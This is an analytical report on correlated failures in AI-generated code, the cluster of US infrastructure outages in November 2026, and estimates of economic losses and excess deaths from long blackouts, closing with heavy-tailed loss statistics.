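The AI programs still did better than the students' programs. They failed about 390 tests each on average, compared with about 700 for the students' programs, and had a third as many joint failures even though there were more AI programs. The models may have had an advantage, because this specification has been public since the 1980s and their training data may include solutions. Majority voting among three AI programs reduced failures further, to 131 tests on average and 419 at most, although the worst single program failed 10,469. Voting worked well against one bad program, but it couldn't correct a mistake that at least two of the three programs shared.

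*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when the same model wrote all of them. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest input a program must accept. This is worrying for infrastructure because backups often take over in such unusual conditions.

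Models also share many errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that this happened 87 per cent of the time on legal questions. In that study, a vote among 15 models answered 84 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered more than 90 per cent correctly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

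The overlap depends heavily on which models one compares. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a measure of how often two models give the same wrong answer ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across only four pairs. It is also unclear whether better models will make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' code failed in more distinctive ways. Both results could be right, because the first study compared wrong answer choices and the second compared failures on software tests. Both studies used models well behind the best of late 2026.

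We can't derive a beta factor for real infrastructure from these experiments. They suggest that using different models gives some protection, though much less than independence would. They don't show that AI programmers share more mistakes with each other than human programmers do. A better reason to expect AI to raise the shared portion of failures is that so few models are in wide use. A thousand companies once employed a thousand different groups of programmers, whose mistakes overlapped only partly, but most of those companies may now get their code from the same three or four models.

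An AI reviewer may approve an AI-written error because it would have made the same one. When Kim and colleagues had models grade one another, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, partly because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, adds that organisations may share data sources, cloud services and update channels as well as models. The review is mainly about attackers, but an honest mistake can spread through the same connections.

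### The outages of November 2026

So many American services failed within a week in November 2026 that people naturally looked for a single cause.

The first big failure was at Microsoft 365, Microsoft's email and office service. Many customers lost access at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's final report. The disruption lasted nearly 24 hours, and its severity varied by region and time. It began with a software fix that Microsoft had made in July to its gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to services such as Outlook. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), based on the preliminary report, explains that the fix contained a defect that could make servers freeze under certain loads. Microsoft had released the fix in stages over several weeks, and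 it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used only older, weaker hardware, which was less susceptible to it.

Three ordinary conditions then coincided. A problem with Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had shifted its traffic onto the gateway that the email service used. An unrelated fault had disabled nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity. It was also the busiest part of the American working day.

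When some servers stopped responding, Microsoft's system automatically sent their users to healthy servers, which then received more traffic than they could handle. If total traffic stays constant, losing 14 per cent of servers raises the load on each remaining server by about 16 per cent, and losing 80 per cent multiplies it by five. In under two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers had stopped responding. Microsoft had separated its regional groups of servers to contain such a failure, but another fault prevented the separation from working.

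Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back, as a Microsoft executive explained in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). This is the metastable pattern, in which a service stays down after the original trigger has gone. The outage also closely fits Perrow's description, because two protective measures, switching Teams to another gateway and moving users to healthy servers, helped the failure spread.

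On the afternoon of 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for almost five hours. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds flooded the agency's telecommunications network. This disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. Investigators found excess network traffic at a radar site in Texas and at a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites.

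Some radios and radar feeds kept working, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the halt. The FAA was still investigating the root cause when it issued its statement. *Why is Everything Breaking?* (Hanna and Muldowney, 1 December) says the final explanation was newly installed fibre-optic cable.

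The following week, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo all had outages, as did an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a spokesperson for the team of Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, had linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches for flaws that AI had found. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Washington Sun report in which three anonymous people said that bank executives and the NSA had given members of Congress the same explanation.

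The explanation is plausible given how much patching these organisations now do. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff patching flaws that one of Anthropic's models had exposed, and had hired 1,000 contractors to help. If each patch had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, a company that installed 170 patches a month would have a 1.7 per cent chance of an outage that month, and one that installed 1,400 would have a 13 per cent chance. Hurried testing would raise both figures. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. He expects the pressure to ease once companies have fixed the underlying problems.

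Officials rejected the idea of a common cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or malicious. The head of a federal bank regulator called the JPMorgan outage an "isolated incident", according to *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the outages were unrelated but acknowledged that security updates can make systems temporarily unstable.

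These statements are compatible with the account from Warner's office. Two banks hurrying for the same reason can install different patches for different flaws and suffer technically unrelated failures. Shared pressure to hurry makes failures more frequent everywhere, but it doesn't make them happen at the same moment, the way a shared bug can.

| Outage | Type | AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A cascade among servers, and a common cause of trouble for all the organisations that relied on them | Microsoft denied that AI agents were responsible |
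| FAA ground stop | A cascade through a shared network | The FAA blamed old equipment and ruled out its SMART data system |
| Banks and the NSA | Separate failures, probably made likelier by the same rush to patch | Indirect, according to Warner's office: AI found the flaws |
| The cluster as a whole | Mostly coincidence, on present evidence | None shown beyond the patching |

Konkel (2026) reported in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* that officials also saw no relation between the ground stop and the Microsoft failure. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, counted seven organisations with major outages in five days. Whether chance could explain that cluster depends on how common such outages are. If about 100 comparable outages happen independently each year, a five-day period with seven or more should occur about once every 25 years,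 but with 200 a year it should occur more than once a year. Reporters also look harder for outages after two large ones, so a cluster can seem bigger than it is.

Commentators drew very different conclusions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, was stuck at Newark airport during the ground stop. In *What could possibly go wrong?*, Marcus (2026) mentioned it alongside the FAA's plan, announced three days earlier, to use an AI flight-routing tool nationwide. The FAA later blamed old network equipment, which does not support a connection. Three days after his first article, Marcus (2026) argued more broadly in *Wake up! America’s infrastructure is melting* that AI "appears to be partly responsible". His examples included a reported attack on the websites of 178 organisations, which would not be an accident. In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely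 related*, Allen (2026) blamed companies for cutting experienced staff and relying on AI-written code.

Woodruff, by contrast, believed Microsoft's denial and argued that all the outages came from systems that people had built and reviewed in the old way. He worries that companies are now weakening that review. Hanna and Muldowney summed up their view as "It's about AI, but it's not about AI".

If Warner's office is right about the patches, Marcus probably is too. Nobody has shown that AI-written code caused any of these outages, so Allen's explanation remains a guess. Woodruff may also be too confident, since a denial that AI agents were responsible doesn't rule out that someone used an AI tool to write the July fix. Still, the Microsoft failure is useful evidence no matter who wrote the fix, because an AI model could easily make the same kind of mistake.

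### What stops an error from spreading

A staged release did not protect Microsoft from the July defect, because the defect needed an unusual combination of conditions. Staged release had also failed to catch CrowdStrike's miscount. If such a combination occurs about once every three months, a two-week rollout has about a one-in-seven chance of encountering it. A longer rollout would improve the odds but leave known security flaws open to attackers for longer, and that problem gets worse as AI finds more flaws. Operators can avoid part of this trade-off by patching the main system first and keeping the backup on the older version for a while. A bad patch then can't disable both at once, though the backup stays vulnerable until it is patched.

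Separating systems limits how far a failure can spread, whatever its cause. The FAA's network recovered once L3Harris disconnected two sites. The agency then disabled the same broadcast function on about 60 similar routers, since the identical design could have caused the same trouble elsewhere. But isolated groups of servers can't share spare capacity during normal operation. Separation can also fail, as Microsoft's did. An operator can test it by deliberately overloading one group of servers and seeing whether the others stay up. For AI systems, Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which means giving a system narrow permissions, isolating it, ensuring its actions can be undone, and requiring human approval where the stakes are high.

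The experiments on shared mistakes suggest that an operator gets little diversity from asking one model for five versions of a program, and changing the prompt hardly helps. Buying from suppliers that use different models works better, especially if the operator first measures which models fail on different inputs. The benefit may disappear if two suppliers quietly use the same model, cloud service or software library, so a buyer needs to know what each product contains. Diversity also can't correct an ambiguous specification, which every model may misread in the same way.

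Running different versions of a program is most useful when a disagreement between them can trigger a safe response. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. An accident therefore required both programs to make the same dangerous mistake at once.

Manual fallback is useful because it doesn't require anyone to predict the cause of the failure. Sharma and Pursiainen would leave split-second tasks, such as balancing load on a grid, to automatic systems with built-in safety limits. They would require human approval before an AI system restores or reconfigures a service, and would put people fully in command during a crisis. This arrangement needs practised staff, as well as radios, paper records and hand controls that don't rely on the failed network.

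Air traffic controllers had enough working radios and radar on 13 November to land every aircraft, but only because the FAA stopped further takeoffs. Trains can also stop safely at a red signal. Stopping a hospital, a waterworks or a power grid would harm people, so staff would have to keep it running by hand at whatever reduced level they could manage.

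## How losses grow with the length of an outage

Running an essential service by hand gets harder and more expensive every day. A rough estimate of the total loss needs four numbers:

loss = N × D × c + H

N is the number of people who lose the service, D is the average number of days they go without it, and c is the cost of one *person-day*, meaning one person without service for one day. H is the harm that remains after the service returns, such as deaths and broken machines.

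### The price of a person-day

A blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage, according to *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI. That works out to about $143 per person per day.

The blackout of August 2003 points to a similar cost. ELCON's *The Economic Impacts of the August 2003 Blackout* (2004), by a group representing large industrial users of electricity, collects three estimates of the total cost: about $6 billion from the US Department of Energy, $4.5 to $8.2 billion from Anderson Economic Group, and $7 to $10 billion from ICF Consulting. More than 50 million people lost power, and most areas had it back within two days. If the average person waited a day and a half, the outage lasted 75 million person-days in total, and the Department of Energy's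 estimate comes to $80 per person-day. Prices have risen by roughly 80 per cent since then, so this is about $145 in today's money.

The uncertainty is large, however. The loss per person-day ranges from $45, using the lowest estimate and an average wait of two days, to $200, using the highest estimate and an average wait of one day. That is about $80 to $360 in today's money. ICF, one of the three groups, did not measure the loss directly but scaled up a cost per unit of electricity from studies of New York's 1977 blackout. As a partial check, a survey of Ohio manufacturers put their direct costs at $1.08 billion and found that the average plant stayed shut for 36 hours. ELCON considered these results consistent with the larger totals.

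National output gives another check on the $143 figure, which is about 60 per cent of the $240 per person that the United States produces each day (about $30 trillion a year in total). Lost output alone can't account for much more than $240. A higher figure has to include spoiled goods, broken equipment, deaths, or a slump that continues after the power returns.

At $143 per person-day, an American blackout would reach $100 billion in any of these ways:

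| People without power | Average days needed |
|---|---|
| 10 million, about the population of Michigan | 70 |
| 50 million, as in 2003 | 14 |
| 100 million | 7 |
| 340 million, the whole country | 2 |

A loss of $1 trillion would take about 7 billion person-days without power, or three weeks for all 340 million Americans. The country has three largely separate grids, so a single collapse would not black out everyone. The Spanish and Portuguese blackout of April 2025 left about 55 million people without power for about ten hours, or 23 million person-days. At the American cost per person-day, that would be a little over $3 billion, enough for a serious incident but only a thirtieth of the loss needed for a national catastrophe.

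### How Lloyd's reached a trillion dollars

The insurance market Lloyd's estimated a $1 trillion loss from a blackout affecting far fewer people. *Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015), written with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, describes attackers who plant malicious software in power station control rooms, disable the safety systems and wreck 50 generators. The blackout covers 15 states and Washington DC, where 93 million people live. About half the area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City have none for up to two weeks. In the most severe version, the attackers wreck 100 generators, and restoring power to almost all of the area takes four weeks.

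*Business Blackout Appendix 2* (Lloyd's, 2015) gives the average outage in each version, which makes it possible to work out the price of a person-day:

| Version | Average outage | Direct loss | Loss of output over five years | Direct loss per person-day | Five-year loss per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 3.78 days | $60.9 billion | $243 billion | $173 | $691 |
| Middle | 8.08 days | $130.2 billion | $544 billion | $173 | $724 |
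| Most severe | 13.83 days | $222.8 billion | $1,024 billion | $173 | $796 |

Johansmeyer cannot reconcile the headline figures with the 2003 blackout. He doesn't see how doubling the number of people affected could multiply a loss of under $10 billion by more than 24, even after allowing for inflation and a more connected economy.

His comparison leaves out duration. Even in the mildest Lloyd's version, people lose about 350 million person-days of power, 4.7 times as many as in 2003 if the average wait then was a day and a half. Inflation from 2003 to 2015 raises the cost by another factor of 1.3. Multiplying a 2003 cost of $10 billion by both factors gives about $61 billion, almost exactly Lloyd's direct loss. The match is partly luck, because $10 billion is the top of the range for 2003, and the Department of Energy's figure would give only $37 billion. Still, Lloyd's direct loss is consistent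 with the 2003 outage.

The remaining factor of four is much more doubtful. The Cambridge researchers assumed that, while the power was off, exports from the region would stop and its consumption and labour productivity would halve. They also assumed that market confidence would fall by 5, 10 or 20 per cent, depending on the version, and used an economic model to estimate the effect on American output over five years. Nobody knows how far confidence would fall. People who learned that a bad update had caused the outage, and that engineers had withdrawn it, would have less to fear than people expecting an unknown attacker to strike again.

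Johansmeyer is therefore right to distrust the trillion-dollar figure, but even the direct losses in the two longer versions exceed $100 billion. An accident that cut power to the same region for as long would be a national catastrophe.

The Lloyd's scenario doesn't show that an accident could cause such an outage, because its attackers choose their targets and switch off the protection first. *The technical limitations of the Lloyd's Cyber report*, published by Control Global, also calls the technical side of the attack too flawed to use. However, one part of the scenario would apply equally to an accident. Utilities keep undamaged generators switched off because nobody yet understands why the others broke, and an AI error that engineers couldn't explain might cause the same delay.

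Lloyd's also judged the scenario likely enough to fall within the one-in-200-year level of risk that insurers must be able to survive, but the historical data in the appendix give little support for that. A thunderstorm in July 2012 is listed as cutting off 153 million customers in one part of a region with only 93 million inhabitants. This is presumably a data-entry error, but the appendix's estimate of how often huge outages occur is based on the same list.

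In a second scenario, from 2023, Lloyd's estimated that a cyberattack on the financial system would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, which is well under 1 per cent of world output in that time. No event in Johansmeyer's loss record comes anywhere near that sum, which is a good reason to be sceptical of the estimate, although none of those events stopped payments in many countries at once.

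Other researchers estimate ripple effects with *input-output models*, which start from tables showing how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose telecommunications loses 40 per cent of its capacity. If retail has a dependence of 0.3 on telecommunications, it loses 12 per cent of its output, and if banking has a dependence of 0.5, it loses 20 per cent. If retail also has a dependence of 0.2 on banking, it loses another 4 per cent. The calculation continues until further losses are negligible. A *dynamic* model also gives each industry a recovery speed and adds up the lost output until every industry has recovered.

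Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes a model of this kind that he and two colleagues applied to six American scenarios. Estimated losses ranged from $0.54 billion, the low estimate for a cloud provider failure, to $62.1 billion, the high estimate for an attack on hospitals. The low estimate for the hospital attack was $6.2 billion, so different assumptions about disruption and recovery changed the estimate tenfold.

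All six results are below $100 billion, which supports the sceptics, but such models can be wrong in either direction. They usually treat dependence as fixed, which can overstate losses, because a shop whose card terminals fail can accept cash. They also tend to assume that losing half the water supply does half the harm of losing all of it, which can understate losses, because a hospital may have to close well before its water runs out. Some of the results look too low. The estimate for a week of impaired telecommunications is $1.5 billion, less than a third of Parametrix's estimate of what the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies.

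### What runs out, and when

The direct loss per person-day is the same in all three Lloyd's versions because the researchers put the same price on each missing kilowatt-hour however long the outage lasted. Their prices came from an Austrian survey that covered outages of up to 48 hours, over which the average cost per kilowatt-hour falls. In wholesale and retail trade, it drops from $81 in a four-hour outage to $37 in a 48-hour one, according to the Lloyd's appendix. A factory loses the batch in its machines only once, and after that its managers can send staff home and plan overtime. A two-minute outage in Taiwan in 1997 cost $11 million, mostly at one plastics factory, while the long outage in central Auckland the following year cost only $56 million.

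Households were the only group in the survey whose cost per kilowatt-hour rose as outages lengthened, from $1.70 to $2.21. The researchers applied the 48-hour costs to every outage and called this a worst case. That holds only if costs per kilowatt-hour keep falling after the second day, but they may well rise once people run out of essentials.

The German parliament's technology assessment office studied this problem in detail. Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010), in *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies*, considered a blackout of at least two weeks across several German states. Their findings suggest roughly this order of failures:

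| Time without power | What fails or runs out |
|---|---|
| First minutes | Landline telephones, electric trains, cash machines and most petrol stations; mobile networks overload |
| First hours | Backup power for many mobile masts; stored water and the power to pump it |
| About one day | Generator fuel on many farms; some dialysis centres and nursing homes have to close |
| Two to three days | Backup power at most food warehouses and for the federal government's own networks |
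| Several days | Food in shops, cash, and many of the bank branches that had stayed open |
| End of the first week | Insulin, stored blood and dialysis fluid, and with them much of the health service |

Many of these failures are connected by diesel. Hospitals, waterworks, telephone exchanges and prisons all have generators, and after a day or more they need deliveries from the same few trucks. Most filling stations can't pump fuel without electricity, and the people organising deliveries can't easily telephone the drivers. A hospital with three days of diesel may therefore have no good way of getting more, even if the country has plenty.

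Water is harder to replace than electricity. Without pumps, water only flows downhill, so higher districts may get none. Toilets block, disease becomes more likely, and fire crews have less water while people are cooking and lighting their homes with open flames. Germany has 5,200 emergency wells, but Petermann and colleagues doubted that the authorities could keep up such measures for long.

Some services would last much longer. Large airports could continue basic operations throughout, and battery radios would still work. Banks and exchanges could keep settling payments with one another. The financial system would fail mainly for customers, who could not pay by card or withdraw cash.

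The German study is carefully reasoned, but it is now 16 years old and the event it examines has never happened there. Some homes have since added solar panels and batteries, while shops have come to rely more on electronic payment. The study also describes a region that stays without power for the full two weeks. In a real restart, operators reconnect areas one by one and can give priority to hospitals and waterworks. In the mildest Lloyd's version, some people wait two weeks, but the average wait is under four days.

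Petermann and colleagues expected a blackout of several weeks to cost several orders of magnitude more than past blackouts, some of which had cost several billion dollars. That seems too high for the economic loss alone, because three orders of magnitude would mean trillions of dollars, comparable to Germany's annual output. At $143 per person per day, two weeks without power for 30 million people would cost $60 billion.

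Public disorder could add to the losses, but it doesn't depend on an outage's length in any simple way. New York's 1977 blackout lasted only 25 hours, yet Johansmeyer cites an estimate that unrest caused up to 80 per cent of the economic damage. The city had stayed calm during a similar blackout in 1965. Johansmeyer argues that existing grievances matter more than the loss of power. He counts only 22 cases worldwide since 1970 in which a disaster led to civil unrest, though other researchers have counted about 200. The German study predicted that some people would become more aggressive and others more helpful.

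If the price of a person-day does rise, long blackouts become much more expensive. Suppose 100 million people lose power for three weeks, and the price starts at $143 and doubles each week. The loss is $700 billion, compared with $300 billion at a constant price. But the price in the third week would be $572, more than twice what the average American produces in a day, so most of that week's loss would have to be lasting harm, above all deaths.

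### Deaths in real blackouts

Official counts miss many deaths caused by a blackout, because a doctor who certifies a heart attack may not know that the patient's home was freezing. Researchers therefore estimate *excess mortality* by predicting from earlier years how many people would have died anyway and subtracting that number from the actual deaths.

About 90 more people than usual died in New York City during the August 2003 blackout, a rise of 28 per cent. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review that describes the original study, lists possible reasons for the increase, including stopped lifts and subways, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. Deaths from causes other than accidents rose by 25 per cent, with a plausible range of 12 to 41 per cent. The risk of death stayed above normal for the rest of the month, according to *Association of Power Outage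 With Mortality and Hospitalizations*.

Estimates of the death toll from the Texas blackouts of February 2021 differ widely. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, including 161 from extreme cold and 19 from carbon monoxide poisoning (Insurance Journal, 2022). BuzzFeed News compared all deaths in the worst week, excluding those from Covid-19, with a statistical prediction and estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. The cold would have killed some of these people even with the power on, but death rates did not jump in neighbouring states, which went through the same storm without such widespread outages.

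Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and large parts of the island had no power for months. The official death toll was 64 until researchers at George Washington University, allowing for the many people who had left the island, estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February (range 2,658 to 3,290). A Harvard-led survey of about 3,300 households produced a higher but much less certain estimate of 4,645 (range 793 to 8,498). Neither estimate separates the effect of the blackout from the hurricane's other effects.

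The Iberian blackout of April 2025 came in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used a model trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 and estimates 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300. Women over 84 accounted for more than half. Officials had confirmed seven deaths. The study found no clear excess in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. Some of the victims may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway. An earlier study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 excess deaths, but its range ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more.

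Nursing homes make it easier to separate the effects of a blackout from those of the weather. After Hurricane Irma struck Florida in 2017, residents of homes that lost power had about 25 per cent higher odds of dying within a week than residents of homes that kept it, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. In Texas in 2021, 231 of 1,174 nursing homes reported losing power or water. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that these losses raised residents' death rate by about 0.13 percentage points.

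Dividing each toll by person-days gives a rough way to compare blackouts of different lengths:

| Blackout | Excess deaths | Assumed person-days | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 167 | 20 million | 8 |
| New York City, 2003 | 90 | 10 million | 9 |
| Texas, 2021 | 702 | 35 million | 20 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 2,975 | 200 to 300 million | 10 to 15 |

The Texas and Puerto Rico figures are based on the assumptions that 20 million people in Texas lost power for an average of 42 hours and that the average Puerto Rico resident had no power for two to three months. Both death tolls include deaths that the weather would have caused even without the outages.

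These rates are surprisingly close, given that one blackout lasted ten hours and another lasted months. If deaths accelerated as sharply as the German study suggested they might, Puerto Rico should have had a far higher rate than Spain. However, Puerto Ricans received food, fuel and generators from outside, and an area with 100 million people would be much harder to supply.

At 10 deaths per million person-days, a week without power for 100 million people would kill about 7,000, making it a national catastrophe in lives as well as in money. Counting each death at $20 million, the value implied by the thresholds in state law, adds $200 to the loss per person-day, more than the entire economic cost. US agencies usually value a life at somewhat less, but deaths roughly double the loss on either valuation.

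At the same rate, a global catastrophe of a million deaths would take 100 billion person-days without power. The whole United States would have to lose power for nearly ten months to reach that total.

### A blackout in a heat wave

Weather can affect losses far more than the length of the outage does. *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone, Gronlund and colleagues, 2023) simulates a blackout in three American cities during a severe five-day heat wave like those each city had already experienced. In the simulation, every home loses power for 48 hours, and power then returns gradually over the next 72.

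| City | Heat deaths with power on | Heat deaths in the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 6 |
| Detroit | 107 | 221 |
| Phoenix | 19 | about 13,250 |

In Phoenix, more than 800,000 people, over half the population, would also need emergency care, and the city has fewer than 3,000 emergency beds. At $143 per person per day, such a short blackout in one city would cost less than $1 billion, but the deaths alone would make it a national catastrophe.

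The Phoenix figure is probably much too high. Stone and colleagues assumed that everyone stays at home and that nobody evacuates old people or opens a cooling centre with a generator. They gave no range for the death toll, which is also very sensitive to how they converted the heat inside each home into an equivalent outdoor temperature. They needed this conversion because research links death rates to outdoor rather than indoor temperature. Almost every home in Phoenix has air conditioning, so indoor temperature normally changes little with the weather, and a rise of a few degrees indoors converts into a huge rise in the equivalent outdoor temperature.

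A city of Phoenix's size normally has perhaps 130 deaths in five days, so 13,250 deaths is about a hundred times the normal number. The study lists a rise in risk of about 5.5 per cent per degree Celsius. By a rough calculation, a hundredfold increase at that rate takes about 85 extra degrees. The model therefore seems to give some residents an equivalent outdoor temperature above the boiling point of water, and no data on human deaths could support an extrapolation that large.

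The team compared its result with deaths among homeless people in the Phoenix area. In 2021, 130 of about 8,200 died of heat, or 1.6 per cent over a whole summer. If those deaths were spread evenly over five months, about 0.05 per cent would have died in any five days, a rate that would mean roughly 760 deaths in a city of 1.45 million. The true number could be several times higher, because deaths cluster on the hottest days and the housed population includes more very old people who are not used to the heat. A toll between several hundred and a few thousand seems more believable than 13,250.

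A software error that blacked out Phoenix for two days in March might cost a few hundred million dollars and kill a handful of people, while the same error in a July heat wave could kill more people than the 2021 Texas storm did. A blackout would also be somewhat more likely during a heat wave, because the heat strains a grid much as the freeze did in Texas.

### Predictions of mass death

The most extreme estimates concern an *electromagnetic pulse* (EMP), the burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth. It could damage electronics and transformers across much of a continent. At a hearing in July 2008, a congressman asked William Graham, who chaired the commission Congress had created to study the danger, about a novel in which nearly all Americans die within a year of such an attack. Graham thought that toll was about right. He reasoned that without modern infrastructure,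 the country could support roughly 30 million people, a tenth of its population, as a rural economy. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, later told Congress that a year-long national blackout could kill up to nine in ten Americans.

Graham acknowledged that nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of that size. He based his figure on an analogy with the nineteenth century, when the United States had about 30 million people, not on a calculation of how much food would remain and who could reach it. The figure also depends on the whole country being without power for about a year, with little repair or foreign help. Much of Puerto Rico was without power for months, and excess deaths were about 0.1 per cent of the population. Graham's prediction is nearly a thousand times higher, and outside aid explains part of that difference.

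Studies of food production after a worldwide loss of industry are more careful. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues modelled harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat after a catastrophe that stops the production of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. In the model, farmers ration the remaining stocks during the first year. Once those run out, world yields fall by 35 to 48 per cent, and by as much as 75 per cent in some heavily industrialised farming regions. The number of deaths would depend on how people responded. Farmers now feed about a third of the world's grain to animals. People could eat much of it instead, but they would have to transport it without normal supplies of fuel.

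Moersdorf and colleagues considered nuclear war, EMP, solar storms and severe pandemics as causes. Their estimates, like Graham's, assume a loss that lasts through at least one harvest and leaves no large unaffected region to send equipment and food. No accidental software failure has come close to meeting either condition. A faulty program could in principle reach computers on every continent within an hour. But to stop the world's farms, it would also have to destroy machinery at thousands of sites or prevent engineers, for most of a year, from restoring a clean copy.

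## Loss records: do accidents or attacks have the heavier tail?

Insurers often estimate extreme losses by fitting a curve to the largest past losses and extending it to losses that nobody has seen yet, whereas estimates of what a long blackout would cost start from an imagined event. If attacks have a heavier tail than accidents, the worst event of the coming decades may well be an attack, even though accidents are more common. If the two tails are alike, the worst event will probably come from whichever kind happens more often.

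### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

Researchers usually describe large losses with a power law:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α)

In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss X is larger than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss counted and α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 1, a tenth of all losses exceed ten times m and a hundredth exceed 100 times m. Each time the threshold x rises tenfold, the share of losses above it falls to about a fifth of its previous value if α is 0.7, and to about a sixteenth if α is 1.2.

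When α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. Sorting the losses into bands shows why. The first band runs from m to ten times m, the next from ten to 100 times m, and so on. Losses in each band are ten times as large as those in the band before, but less common. With α = 0.7 they are a fifth as common, so each band adds twice as much to the average as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. With α = 1.2 each band adds only 63 per cent as much as the one before, and the average is six times m.

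Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that nobody can lose an infinite amount of money but argue that models with an infinite mean often fit real losses best over the observed range. In practice, an infinite mean means that the average of past losses will tend to keep rising as the record gets longer, because eventually a new loss outweighs many of the earlier ones.

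The same formula gives the typical size of the largest loss. Among n losses, the expected number above x is n × (x/m)^(−α). This equals one when x = m × n^(1/α), so the largest of n losses is usually around that size.

Suppose a country suffers 1,000 attacks with α = 0.7 and 10,000 accidents with α = 1.2, with the same m for both. The largest attack then causes a loss of about 19,000 times m, and the largest accident about 2,200 times m. Roughly 40 events of each kind cause losses above 100 times m, and beyond that size attacks outnumber accidents. The worst event has about a 91 per cent chance of being an attack, although accidents are ten times as common overall.

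These numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If α for accidents were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the largest accident would cost about 28,000 times m, more than the largest attack. One would need to know both values of α quite precisely to say whether accidents or attacks have the worse extremes.

### How researchers estimate α

The most common method, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest losses. It divides each loss by a threshold, takes the natural logarithm of each ratio and averages the logarithms. The estimate of α is one divided by that average. For example, three losses of 2, 4 and 10 times the threshold have logarithms of 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, which average 1.46, so α is about 0.68. When the sample is small, one event can change the estimate a lot. If the largest loss had been 100 times the threshold instead of 10, α would be about 0.45.

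Published figures are also easy to misread because authors define "tail index" in opposite ways. Chen and Wang use the term for α. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, use it for ξ, which equals 1/α, so a higher number means a heavier tail. Many blackout studies instead report the exponent of the probability density, which equals α + 1. A tail with α = 1.24 can therefore be reported as 1.24, 0.81 or 2.24.

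### Stolen records, bank losses and police reports

One of the earliest estimates for cyber losses is based on stolen records instead of money. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 incidents, mainly in the United States, in which organisations lost control of personal data between 2000 and 2008. For incidents affecting more than about 70,000 people, they estimated α at 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of incidents rose steeply until mid-2006, but the distribution of their sizes hardly changed, and it was similar for companies, universities, government agencies and medical organisations.

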